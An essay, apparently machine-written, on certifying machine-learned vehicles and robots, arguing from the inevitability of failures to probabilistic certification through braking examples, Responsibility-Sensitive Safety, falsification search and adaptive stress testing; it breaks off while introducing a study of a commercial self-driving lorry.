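# Certifying machine-learned vehicles and robots: from the existence of failures to their probability

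## Learned controllers, failures and certification

A cyber-physical system is a machine, such as a car, aircraft, drone or robot arm, whose software and physical parts act on each other over time. Engineers used to write all of this software as explicit rules, and they still write much of it that way. For tasks that are hard to write rules for, such as recognising a pedestrian in a camera image, they now fit a mathematical model, usually a neural network, to many examples. A learned controller is control software whose behaviour comes wholly or partly from data in this way.

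Before a machine with a learned controller carries passengers or works next to people, someone has to certify that it is safe enough for that use. A determined tester can almost always find some circumstance in which such a machine fails, so finding a failure does little to tell a good machine from a bad one. Many researchers have therefore concluded that certification must rest on an estimate of how likely the machine is to fail.

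*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by aerospace, rail and car engineers, explains that data, rather than instructions, determine what a learned component does. This matters to a certifier because a reviewer can compare a classical algorithm's instructions with its requirements, but can't do the same with a network's millions of fitted numbers. The data are also an incomplete specification, since nobody can collect every image a camera might deliver. The white paper covers only components that finish learning before they enter service, which its contributors thought a reasonable first step for certification.

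### The closed loop

An autonomous machine typically has sensors, decision and control logic, and actuators such as brakes, motors or control surfaces. *Safe AI*, a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, gives automated emergency braking as an example. A learned component continually senses the road, a decision module assesses the situation, and the system starts a manoeuvre. These steps form a closed loop with the surroundings because braking changes the gap to the car in front, which changes the next camera image and possibly the next decision.

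Because of the loop, an error in a component and a failure of the machine are different events. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, began with the finding that tiny deliberate changes to an input can make a learned component's output wrong, and asked whether such errors can make the entire system fail. They do not always do so. Suppose a car's camera delivers 30 images a second and its detector misses the vehicle ahead in one image out of a thousand. The detector then errs about twice a minute, but if the misses come singly the car may never hit anything, because a correct image arrives a thirtieth of a second later. A car can also read every image correctly and still collide because it follows too closely.

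*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) defines failure probability for the model alone, as the long-run frequency of incorrect responses to inputs as they actually occur. Converting that figure into a collision rate requires an account of the rest of the control loop.

### Safety properties and three validation tasks

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines a safety property as a statement that a certain bad event will not occur. In one of its examples, from aircraft collision avoidance, two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. A single recorded flight can refute such a property, but no finite recording can refute a claim that something good will eventually happen, because it might still happen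 after the recording ends.

A failure is a run of the system in its environment that violates the safety property. The property can concern the environment as well as the machine, as "no collision with pedestrians" does, and a violation counts as a failure regardless of who is to blame.

The survey by Corso and colleagues represents everything in the environment that can disturb the system, such as sensor noise, weather or the behaviour of other drivers, as a sequence of disturbances x. A probability density p(x), which analysts build from expert knowledge or from data, describes how likely each sequence is. The system and the rest of the environment stay fixed, so x determines the whole run, written f(x). A run violates the safety property ψ when f(x) ∉ ψ, and the failure set contains every x for which this happens.

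- Falsification: find any x such that f(x) ∉ ψ.
- Most-likely failure analysis: among all x with f(x) ∉ ψ, find the one with the largest p(x).
- Failure probability estimation: compute P_fail = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}], where the bracket equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over disturbances drawn from p(x).

Falsification looks for any one member of the failure set and does not use p(x). The second task finds the member with the highest density. The third measures the probability of the whole set, and Corso and colleagues link it to acceptance and certification.

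Engineers can do all of these tasks by treating the system as a black box, which means feeding in disturbances and watching the run without looking inside the controller. But the search space is huge. With ten possible disturbances at each of 100 time steps, there are 10^100 different sequences.

### A braking example

In this example, which uses illustrative numbers, a car with a learned controller follows another car along a straight road. Both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), 15 m apart. The leader brakes at a constant rate of b m/s² until it stops. The follower's controller takes 0.5 s to react and can then brake at no more than 6 m/s².

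A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v travels v²/(2a) before it stops. The leader therefore covers 400/(2b) = 200/b metres. The follower covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m while its controller reacts and another 400/12 ≈ 33.3 m under braking. To stop without touching the leader, it needs an initial gap of

10 + 33.3 − 200/b metres.

With 15 m available, the follower collides when b exceeds about 7.06 m/s². (If the leader brakes more gently than about 5.2 m/s², the cars come closest before they stop and the formula is slightly off, but a gap of 5 m is then enough.)

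| Leader brakes at (m/s²) | Gap needed (m) | Outcome with a 15 m gap |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10.0 | follower stops 5.0 m short |
| 7 | 14.8 | follower stops 0.2 m short |
| 8 | 18.3 | collision at 6.3 m/s |
| 9 | 21.1 | collision at 8.6 m/s |

In the survey's notation, the disturbance x is the single number b, the run f(x) is the motion of the two cars, and ψ requires the gap to stay above zero. The failure set is every b above 7.06, so falsification succeeds if it tries b = 8. If drivers brake hard less often than they brake gently, the likeliest failure lies just above 7.06, where the cars barely touch. The failure probability is the share of the leader's braking manoeuvres that exceed 7.06. The calculation so far does not give this share, because it depends on how drivers brake in traffic.

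In real cases, the tester of a learned controller usually has no such formula, only the results of test runs, and the car ahead can do far more than brake at a constant rate. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab describes failures of an adaptive cruise control system that depended on complicated lead-vehicle motions, which ordinary random sampling would seldom produce.

### Certification as a decision

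Delseny and colleagues use "certification" broadly, without assuming an external authority, so a manufacturer's own decision to release a vehicle can count. The National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes an eight-step safety assessment that starts with identifying hazards and ends with certification and documentation. Some sectors and jurisdictions require a formal certificate, but evidence of compliance is necessary in all of them.

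In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must demonstrate that their system poses "no unreasonable risk" and drives at least as well as a competent human. They must support this with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, and keep monitoring the vehicles after deployment. Both standards allow some failures, since even competent drivers crash.

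The legal effect of an approval depends on the agreement it falls under. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report, explains that the forum wrote the same rules into two existing agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, manufacturers can sell a vehicle produced in one member country in the others without further controls. The United States, Canada and China voted under the 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition. UN News expected the rules to enter into force in roughly a month, but an official of the responsible working party told AFP to expect January 2027.

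Whoever decides whether to certify a system does so for a stated operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and tasks in which the system is meant to work. A certificate covers nothing outside that domain.

### The argument for estimating failure probability

The reasoning that leads from unavoidable failures to probabilistic certification has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Every realistic candidate system has failures somewhere in its operational design domain.
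2. The fact that a failure exists therefore cannot separate acceptable systems from unacceptable ones.
3. What separates them is how often they fail and how badly.
4. Engineers can estimate this with enough confidence to act on it.
5. Therefore certification must rest on such estimates.

Statements that sound like premise 1 are easy to find, but they do not all support it equally. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) states the premise itself, calling failure cases "inevitable" in its introduction, but offers no proof. The National Academies conclude that learned perception "will never be perfect", but this concerns component errors, which the loop may compensate for. The post from the Stanford AI Lab says that engineers cannot guarantee the safety of complex systems in physical environments in all situations. This claim is weaker still, because a system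 that nobody can prove safe might, in principle, be safe.

Premise 2 needs little beyond premise 1, because a test that every candidate fails cannot rank them. This holds only if every candidate fails. If one manufacturer could build a useful car with an empty failure set, the existence of failures in its rivals' cars would be a good reason to reject those cars.

To see what premise 3 changes, it helps to look at how conventional software gets through certification. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) offers a theory of the process. Careful development and review give the certifier confidence that faults are rare, and from this the certifier infers that failures will be rare as well. Let q be the probability that the software contains no fault at all, and r the probability that faulty software fails on a given demand, say one flight. The probability of failure on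 a demand is then r(1 − q), and the probability of surviving n independent demands is

q + (1 − q)(1 − r)^n.

The first term stays the same however large n becomes. With q = 0.99 and r = 1 in 10,000 (again illustrative numbers), the software has a 99% chance of completing 100,000 flights without failure. For a learned controller, Premise 1 in effect sets q to zero, which drops that chance below 0.01%. Good engineering can then raise the chance only by lowering r, not by making perfection more likely, so a certifier needs some estimate of r to tell whether the engineering has worked.

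P_fail also ignores how badly a system fails. In the braking example, a leader that brakes at 7.1 m/s² causes a bump at 1.4 m/s and one that brakes at 9 m/s² causes a crash at 8.6 m/s, but each counts as one failure. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) defines residual risk as the average, over all scenarios, of a score for how unsafe each scenario is. The failure rate is the special case in which the score can only be 0 or 1.

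He and colleagues also give the fullest statement of the overall argument. They contrast proving that a system is safe in every possible scenario with proving that its residual risk is below a threshold θ chosen in advance. They consider the first impractical for machines that need complex learned models and must cope with many environments, and they argue for the second. They still want the risk bound to be proved, because an ordinary simulation study samples from an approximation of the vehicle and its surroundings and may understate the risk.

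Their paper also shows why premise 4 is the most vulnerable of the four. The number of scenarios grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the environment, and dangerous scenarios are so rare that most data contain almost no information about them. For aircraft, they cite a threshold of 10^-9 per flight hour. At such levels, a certifier can at best hope for a confidence bound, which is an upper limit on the failure probability produced by a method with a small, known chance of being wrong.

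The conclusion can be read in a strong or a weak sense. In the strong sense, a bound on the failure probability is itself the certificate. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) comes close to this. Its certificate is a mathematical claim, established before deployment, that the failure probability in a stated domain does not exceed a set value. Fairness, explainability and behaviour outside that domain are left to other instruments. In the weak sense, certification requires an estimate of the failure probability along with other evidence. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, call the estimate "an important step" in certification. According to *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the European aviation regulator EASA considers the estimate necessary but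 insufficient without further evidence of how the model performs.

The new UN rules fit the strong reading badly. According to a record of the forum's March 2026 session published by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, the drafts relied less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring in service and a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its use. An estimate of failure probability can be part of that evidence, but regulators who work this way have not based the decision on it alone.

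## Why some failure almost surely exists

People who accept premise 1 by calling failures inevitable can mean four different things, some much easier to defend than others.

- Non-empty failure set: at least one possible circumstance leads to a failure.
- Positive probability: circumstances that lead to a failure make up more than a zero share of actual use.
- Failure in service: at least one failure will happen during the life of the fleet.
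- Design fault: the system contains a mistake that its engineers could in principle correct.

A positive failure probability implies a non-empty failure set, but the reverse does not hold, because the circumstances in the set may never arise in use. Design faults are also distinct from failures. A faultless car can be in a crash that another driver causes, and a faulty line of code may never run in a situation where it matters.

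Failure in service follows from a positive probability once the fleet makes enough trips. Suppose that a car fails on 1 trip in 10 million and that the fleet makes 100 million independent trips, which 10,000 cars would do in 500 days at 20 trips a day. The expected number of failures is 10, and the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 10^-7)^(10^8) ≈ 1 − e^-10 ≈ 99.995%.

The 99.995% chance of at least one failure assumes that failures are independent, but the expected total of ten does not. If a shared cause such as a snowstorm made failures arrive ten at a time, the expected total would still be ten, but in an average of one batch, and the chance of at least one failure would drop to about 63%. The chance also depends on the failure rate per trip. At 1 failure in 10 billion trips, the same fleet would have about a 1% chance of any failure.

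### Crashes that other road users force

The simplest argument for premise 1 does not depend on machine learning. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, observe that a tester can almost always produce a failure in domains such as driving, because an oncoming car can swerve into the lane at the last moment. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s and the other driver crosses the line when they are 20 m apart. They meet after half a second, the reaction time of the controller in the braking example. Even a controller that reacted instantly would have slowed by only 3 m/s.

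Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, make the same point about ordinary traffic. They call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any future time. A car in the middle lane of a busy highway, with others in front, behind and on both sides, has no absolutely safe action, since nothing it does can stop another car from driving into it. Every highway with more than two lanes leads to this position, so a car that had to avoid it would have to stay parked.

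Koren (2021) extends the claim from cars to any agent that acts in a large, continuous and complex space, writing in *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation* that forcing a failure is almost always possible.

Some forced crashes are less clear-cut than the swerve. In a simulation from *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020), a car waits to turn left onto a busy road. The last car coming from the left signals a turn but drives straight on. The waiting car's rules assume that a signalling car will turn, so it pulls out too early and crashes. The other driver's signal was misleading, but a more cautious driver might have waited. The controller followed hand-written rules, so replacing learned software with conventional software would not remove failures of this kind.

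Forced crashes show that the failure set is not only non-empty but has positive probability, because people do swerve and signal wrongly, and a swerve causes a crash over a whole range of distances and angles. These crashes do not show that the car has a design fault. The argument also depends on the operational design domain, and it doesn't apply to a robot that works alone in a fenced hall.

### Errors in learned perception

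A second argument does concern learning. Dreossi and colleagues note that a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take 256^(1,000 × 600 × 3) different values, a number with more than four million digits. Any training set covers only a tiny fraction of these values, so the network has to generalise to the rest.

However, a large input space does not by itself mean that a program fails somewhere. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs and can be right on all of them, because one short rule covers every case and a reviewer can check it. A learned detector has no such rule. Dreossi and colleagues report that researchers do not agree on what it would mean for a perception component to be correct, and they conclude that one cannot expect to prove the correctness of the systems they study. The belief that every detector errs somewhere rests on experience rather than on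 this lack of proof, since researchers keep finding images that fool even well-trained networks.

An error in the detector causes a crash only if the control loop fails to compensate for it. To find the situations where this can happen, Dreossi and colleagues analyse the car with two imaginary detectors, one always right and one always wrong. Detector errors can affect safety only in situations where the car is safe with the first detector but not with the second.

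Even there, the loop can tolerate some errors. In the braking example, the follower has 5 m to spare when the leader brakes at 6 m/s². Each missed image delays its braking and uses up 0.67 m of that margin, so it can miss seven images in a row but not eight. Successive images are nearly identical, so whatever hides the leader in the first one, such as low sun behind an unusual trailer, will probably hide it in the next seven. Eight successive misses are therefore probably far more likely than 10^-24, which would be their probability if the detector missed one image in a thousand at random.

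Engineers have also found failures in a system close to market. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports the first use of two guided search methods on a commercial self-driving truck system, after earlier work on simple academic driver models. Both methods found rare failures in simulation where ordinary random testing found none. Results from one truck system can't establish that all such systems have failures, but they show that passing a set of random tests is weak evidence that a system has none.

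### Trying to empty the failure set

In the braking example, the follower needs a gap of 43.3 − 200/b metres, where b is the leader's braking rate in m/s². With a gap of 30 m instead of 15 m, it collides only if b exceeds 15. Removing failures altogether, however hard the leader brakes, would take a gap of about 43.3 m.

Few drivers could brake that hard. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) write in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that most vehicles are not designed to brake above 1 g, or 9.8 m/s², although they doubt that this limit holds for every vehicle on public roads. If only the leader's brakes could stop it, and no leader could brake harder than 15 m/s², the failure set would be non-empty but have probability zero.

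A collision can also stop the leader. If it runs into the back of a stationary lorry and comes to rest within a metre, it decelerates at about 200 m/s². The follower then needs a gap of 42.3 m, and with a gap of 30 m it hits the wreck at about 12 m/s. Only a gap above 43.3 m prevents a collision for every value of b. At 20 m/s, this is slightly more than the 40 m given by the two-second rule.

A gap of 44 m therefore leaves no failures in the model, where the only disturbance is the leader's braking. On a real road, another driver can move into the gap. The follower will hit a car that cuts in 10 m ahead at the same speed and brakes harder than 6 m/s² before the follower has dropped back. The follower's braking rate is also an assumption. Koopman and colleagues list overheated or wet brakes, worn tyres, ice and spilled cargo among the things that can reduce it. They also describe an icy valley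 in which the car ahead slides up the far slope and then back down into its follower, so no gap calculated for a leader that comes to a stop is enough.

Each remedy in this sequence removes the failures the analyst had in mind and leaves those that involve a variable outside the model. This pattern explains why the absence of failures in a model is weak evidence of their absence on the road, though it does not prove that the list of variables never ends.

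### Counting only preventable failures

Many of these crashes seem an unfair test of a self-driving car because no driver could have avoided them. A critic of premise 1 can therefore propose a different safety property, "no collision that the car could have prevented", and argue that a good car might satisfy it everywhere. A single preventable crash would then be enough to reject a car.

The most developed version of this idea is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed at Mobileye, a maker of driving systems. They accept that no car can avoid all accidents and aim for one that never causes any. They turn tort law's duty of care, the obligation to take reasonable care not to harm others, into mathematical rules. These rules cover hitting a car from behind, cutting in, right of way and limited visibility, and they require a car to avoid any accident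 it can avoid without causing another. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains that RSS is more about breaking safety down into conditions that someone can check than about how to drive.

The rule for following another car shows how this works. Let v_r and v_f be the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may still accelerate, at a rate of at most a. Afterwards it brakes at b_r or more, while the front car brakes at b_f or less. The safe distance is

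d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f),

or zero if the result is negative. The first two terms give the distance that the rear car covers before it brakes, the third its braking distance, and the last the braking distance of the front car. With both speeds at 20 m/s, ρ = 0.5 s, b_r = 6 m/s² and a = 0, this is the formula from the braking example.

When the distance falls below d, the rear car must accelerate at no more than a for the time ρ, then brake at b_r or more until the distance is safe again. RSS calls this the proper response. The proof that the rear car never hits the front car is by induction. No collision can happen while the distance is safe. When the distance becomes unsafe, the formula guarantees enough room for the proper response, which ends with a safe distance or with the rear car at a standstill. The same reasoning then applies the next time the distance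 becomes unsafe.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define similar distances and responses for sideways movement, junctions and pedestrians, and prove that no collisions occur if everyone follows the rules. A road user is responsible for an accident if it failed to make the proper response. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) adds a machine-checked proof, in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, that the rules prevent collisions in the direction of travel.

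So RSS provides an exception to premise 1. A car whose decisions follow RSS can have an empty failure set if "failure" means a collision for which the car is responsible and if the model's assumptions hold.

One of them is the value of b_f. Suppose regulators set it at 8 m/s². The follower then keeps a gap of 18.3 m and will hit a leader that brakes at 9 m/s², but it bears no responsibility, because the leader exceeded the limit. Under the literal definition, this remains true even if a falling boulder stopped the leader. A higher limit would cover more of these cases but require larger gaps. With an infinite limit, the follower would have to treat every car ahead as if it stood still, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject because traffic could not flow. They want regulators to choose reasonable values.

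Koopman and colleagues calculate safe distances for two cars at 25 m/s that range from 1.4 m to 727 m, depending on how well each car is assumed to brake. They also found that the original formula, which compares only the cars' stopping positions, can miss a collision midway through braking if the rear car has the better brakes.

A car must also measure speeds and distances before it can apply the formula. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a car with a provably safe driving policy can still cause accidents through hardware failures, software bugs or sensing mistakes. They set a target of one such accident in 10^9 hours. Koopman and colleagues likewise see a non-zero probability that a run of bad sensor readings causes a crash. They propose dividing the operational design domain into small regions, such as dry flat roads or icy hills, and proving safety within each where that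 is possible. The car may still misidentify the region it is in, and they treat that uncertainty as a matter of probability.

### The case against a list of exceptions

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, object to separating crashes that are the car's fault from the rest. They argue that trying to exclude scenarios in which the car is not to blame leads to logical inconsistency, a specification that grows combinatorially, and subjective judgements of fault.

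In their example, an out-of-control truck approaches a self-driving car from behind, and the car escapes by running a red light, without further incident. This is incorrect under a plain rule against running red lights, but correct if the rule has an exception for emergencies. The exception then needs a limit on how far the car may endanger people nearby, and reasonable people will set that limit differently. They call correctness as a yes-or-no property "a concept defined by its exceptions".

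The charge of inconsistency is the weakest part of this argument when applied to RSS. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their definitions so that a car's duties towards different neighbours cannot conflict. Each neighbour limits the car's acceleration, and the car obeys the strictest limit. O'Kelly and colleagues do not show a contradiction in those definitions. However, *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the original proposal states its rules through equations of motion without formalising them in logic, so nobody can derive all their consequences. The machine-checked proof in *Slow Down, Move Over* fills this gap only for movement along the lane.

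The charge of subjectivity is much harder to answer, and one of RSS's own examples supports it. A car follows another at a safe distance. The car in front swerves at the last moment, and the follower hits a stationary car that had been hidden from view in the lane. The follower did nothing wrong, because it was entitled to assume that the car in front would keep a safe distance from any obstacle. The car that swerved broke the rules but was not part of the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that such an accident may have no clear responsible party. If RSS required every driver to allow for a hidden stationary car, a car at 30 m/s that can brake at 10 m/s² would need a gap of about 45 m, and highway drivers often keep much less.

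Another problem with counting only blameworthy crashes is that it omits some injuries. Under RSS, a car is not responsible for hitting a pedestrian who steps out against a red light when the car is already too close to stop. A certifier who wants to know how many people a fleet will injure has to count this collision too, even though it may be legally fair not to blame the car. Legal standards of preventability can still help decide which rate of harm is acceptable.

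O'Kelly and colleagues propose to replace the verdict with a probability. They assign each run x a safety score f(x), such as the shortest time to collision at any moment of the run, and ask how probable it is that the score is at or below a threshold γ in normal traffic. They estimate this probability for a highway scenario in simulation. The method counts a dangerous run no matter who caused it, so it needs no judgement about fault and no list of exceptions. Someone must still choose γ, and so decide which runs are acceptable. O'Kelly and colleagues also say that the probability is meaningful only to the extent that the distribution of traffic behaviour can be estimated.

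### Which meanings of premise 1 survive

If every collision counts as a failure, any car that shares the road with human drivers has a non-empty failure set and a positive failure probability. In a large fleet, at least one failure in service is then close to certain. This holds whether a human, a rule-based controller or a learned controller is driving.

If only blameworthy collisions count, the decision-making part of a car may have no failures within its model, but the complete car still has a positive failure probability. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the average American driver's time on the road at just under 300 hours a year. At that rate, 3.3 million cars would drive about 10^9 hours a year, and a fleet that exactly met the researchers' target would cause about one accident in that time. Over ten years, the expected number is 10, and the chance of at least one is again 99.995%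 if accidents are independent.

None of the arguments shows that every system contains a design fault, and simple enough components may have none. Premise 1 requires only a positive failure probability, whether or not the cause counts as a fault.

The premise that some failure almost surely exists is weakest for machines in narrow, closed domains. If a machine has simple sensing, is used for few hours and meets no other agents that could force a failure, any argument that failure is unavoidable has to rest on the details of that machine, and a certifier has reason to look for a proof that it has no failures.

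## What finding a failure proves

Premise 2 is that the existence of a failure cannot distinguish acceptable systems from unacceptable ones. Falsification, the usual way to establish that a failure exists, produces either a failing run or a report that the search found none. Whether premise 2 is right depends on what a certifier can conclude from each result.

### From a safety property to a search

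Testers usually write the safety property in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, use a simulated car with an automatic gearbox as their running example. The car starts from rest, and its speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. In the notation of the logic this is

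G[0,20] (speed ≤ 120),

where G means "at every moment in the interval".

A program can then compute the robustness of any run, a number that is positive if the run satisfies the property and negative if it violates it. The size of the number shows by how much. For the comparison "speed ≤ 120", the robustness at a given moment is 120 minus the speed. For "at every moment", the program takes the smallest value over the interval, for "at some moment" it takes the largest, and for "and" it takes the smaller of the two parts' values. If the property is that the speed stays at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds, the robustness of a whole run is 120 minus the highest speed in that time.

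Ten numbers describe each run: the throttle at seven points in time and the brake at three. Full throttle at the first three points and none after that brings the car to 119.6 within the interval, a robustness of about 0.4. Full throttle throughout brings it to 120.2, a robustness of about −0.2, so the search has found a failure.

In the braking example, the property is that the gap stays above zero, and the robustness is the smallest gap during the run. For the follower that starts 15 m behind, the robustness is 5.0 m when the leader brakes at 6 m/s², 0.2 m at 7 m/s² and −3.3 m at 8 m/s² (if the simulation lets the cars overlap). The falling values direct the search towards harder braking. Pass/fail results alone would have given it no direction after the first two runs, because both pass.

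Search methods differ mainly in how they choose the next run. In *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025) train a neural network or a decision tree to imitate the system, then look for failures in the imitation, which takes less computation to run. They repeat each candidate on the original system, because the imitation may fail where the original does not. A run that fails on the original proves that a failure exists, at least in simulation, and anyone with the same simulator can check it.

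### When the search finds nothing

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use a large language model to choose the runs. The prompt contains the formula, the input names and the results of up to ten earlier runs, including when each came closest to a violation. The model outputs a new set of inputs, the simulator runs them, and the loop repeats until the robustness is negative or the model has used 100 simulations. The language model ranked first or joint first on 14 of 21 properties from a 2025 falsification competition.

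For the speed limit of 120, random sampling found no failure in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each. The language model found one on its first simulation in all ten attempts. The input names were a large part of the reason. A smaller model needed an average of 1.4 simulations when the prompt included the names and the formula. Without them, it needed about 25 and found no failure in one of its ten attempts.

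But the language model also missed failures that other tools found. One property concerns the selected gear, which changes in whole steps, so the robustness stays at fixed levels and gives the search no direction. The language model never found a violation in ten attempts. The best tool in the competition found one every time, after 8.7 simulations on average, and even random sampling succeeded once.

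Each comparison applied different searches to the same system. A search that finds no failures therefore doesn't prove that the system is safe. The effort needed to find a failure is also a poor measure of how dangerous a system is, because it depends so heavily on what the searcher knows.

A tester who wants to conclude more from a search that found no failure needs a coverage argument, which is a reason to believe that the runs tried represent the runs not tried. Corso and colleagues describe several measures of how well a set of tests fills the space of disturbances, such as the radius of the largest ball that contains no test. For the car with the automatic gearbox, trying every combination of ten values for each of the ten throttle and brake settings would take more than 300 years at one second per run. Even then, a failure could lie between two neighbouring tests that both pass, so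 the argument also needs an assumption about how the system behaves between tests.

In *Part-X*, Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) present an algorithm meant to supply such an argument. Falsification gives no guarantee when the search finds no failure, and they see this as a major obstacle to using it in certification.

1. It runs some tests in the space of inputs and fits a Gaussian process to the results. This is a statistical model that predicts the robustness at untested points and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction.
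2. If even the pessimistic predictions are above zero throughout a region, the algorithm classifies the region as satisfying the property. If even the optimistic ones are below zero, it classifies the region as violating it.
3. It cuts every undecided region into smaller ones, runs more tests there and fits a separate model to each.
4. It keeps testing the classified regions too, and reopens any whose classification no longer holds.
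5. It stops when it has used up its budget or when every region is either classified or too small to cut.

The result is a map of where failures lie and an estimate of the falsification volume, the share of the search space that violates the property. Pedrielli and colleagues also derive probabilistic bounds on how much of the space the algorithm misclassifies. An engineer can also feed in tests chosen by another tool to assess how much evidence that tool's search provides when it finds no failures.

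The guarantee requires the robustness function to vary smoothly within each of a number of regions, and the statistical model to predict well in a cross-validation test. The proof also treats certain model parameters as known, although in practice engineers have to estimate them from the tests. These assumptions are easier to accept for a gearbox than for a camera-based detector, which may fail at one angle of the sun even if tests at neighbouring angles show no sign of a problem.

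The falsification volume also depends on the limits of the search, so it is not a failure probability. If a tester searches braking rates from 0 to 10 m/s² for the 15 m follower, the failures above 7.06 m/s² fill 29% of the range. Extending the search to 20 m/s² raises this to 65%, although the car and the traffic are the same.

### Two followers that fail the same test

The follower that keeps a gap of 15 m collides when the leader brakes harder than 7.06 m/s². The one that keeps 30 m collides only above 15 m/s², which in practice means that the leader has hit something. A search that includes crashes by the leader finds a failure in both followers, so both get the same verdict. But if the leader exceeds 7.06 m/s² in 1 braking manoeuvre out of 10,000 and 15 m/s² in 1 out of 10 million (illustrative numbers), the first follower fails a thousand times as often as the second.

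Ranking the cars by their lowest robustness would not solve this in general. If the leader decelerates at 200 m/s², the values are −27.3 m for the first car and −12.3 m for the second, which happens to be the right order. But a third car that keeps a gap of 44 m and loses its brakes completely once in a billion manoeuvres would rank last despite failing least often, because without brakes it would never stop and its robustness would fall below −100 m in a ten-second run.

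A pass/fail test can be restricted to circumstances that a good car ought to handle. If the leader's braking is limited to 10 m/s², the 15 m follower fails and the 30 m follower passes, as it should. This is a reasonable test, and a car that crashed whenever its leader braked gently would deserve immediate rejection. However, both cars pass with a limit of 7 m/s², and both fail with a limit of 20 m/s². Choosing a sensible limit requires some idea of how often drivers brake that hard, so the test still depends on judgements about frequency. Two cars that both fail within the limit also get the same verdict, even if one fails far more often.

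Premise 2 therefore holds with a qualification. A failure can disqualify a system only if the circumstances that produce it are common enough.

### The likeliest failure

If common failures matter more than rare ones, a tester can look for the most likely failure. Adaptive stress testing does this by treating the environment as an opponent that makes a move at every time step. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) adapted the method from aircraft collision avoidance to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The opponent controls the pedestrian's acceleration and the size of the errors in the car's sensor readings.

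A learning algorithm plays this opponent over many simulated runs and tries to collect as much reward as possible. In the standard form that Corso and colleagues give, each move earns the logarithm of its probability, and a run that ends without a failure incurs a penalty. The probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of its moves, so its logarithm is their sum:

log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_T),

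where each term is the probability of a move given the situation at that moment. If the penalty is large enough, the highest total reward belongs to the likeliest failure.

Koren and colleagues replaced the probability of a move with a measure of how far it departs from expected behaviour. They penalised each run without a collision by 10,000 plus 1,000 times the final distance between car and pedestrian, which led early attempts to bring the pedestrian closer to the car. Both learning algorithms they tried found collisions. The car ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road, and the search exploited this.

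Koren and colleagues compared two search algorithms. One found collisions that were more likely than those the other found, and it used fewer simulation steps. The most likely failure that a search finds may therefore not be the most likely one that exists. The ranking of failures by likelihood also depends on the assumed model of pedestrians, who on average keep walking at the same speed in the same direction. Koren and colleagues leave a more realistic model to future work.

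Even a perfect search for the likeliest failure would not give the failure probability. Suppose that system A can fail in only one way, with a probability of 1 in a million per run. System B can fail in a million distinct ways, each with a probability of 1 in 100 million. Judged by its likeliest failure, B looks a hundred times safer than A. But B's failures add up to

1,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 1%,

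so B actually fails 10,000 times as often. This matters for real machines because a slightly different swerve or sensor error often leads to the same crash. When disturbances vary continuously, as accelerations do, each exact run even has probability zero. The search then compares probability densities, which say nothing about the size of the region around the peak.

### A commercial lorry under three kinds of test

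*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, a July 2026 paper by researchers from Stanford and Torc Robotics, reports how these methods performed on a commercial planner for self-driving lorries. In the main scenario, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the lorry on a highway while random errors distort the lorry's estimate of that vehicle's position. A failure is a collision between the two. The typical error grows with distance, and the researchers chose its size to represent the worst sensor that a safety requirement would allow, rather than measuring a real sensor's errors.

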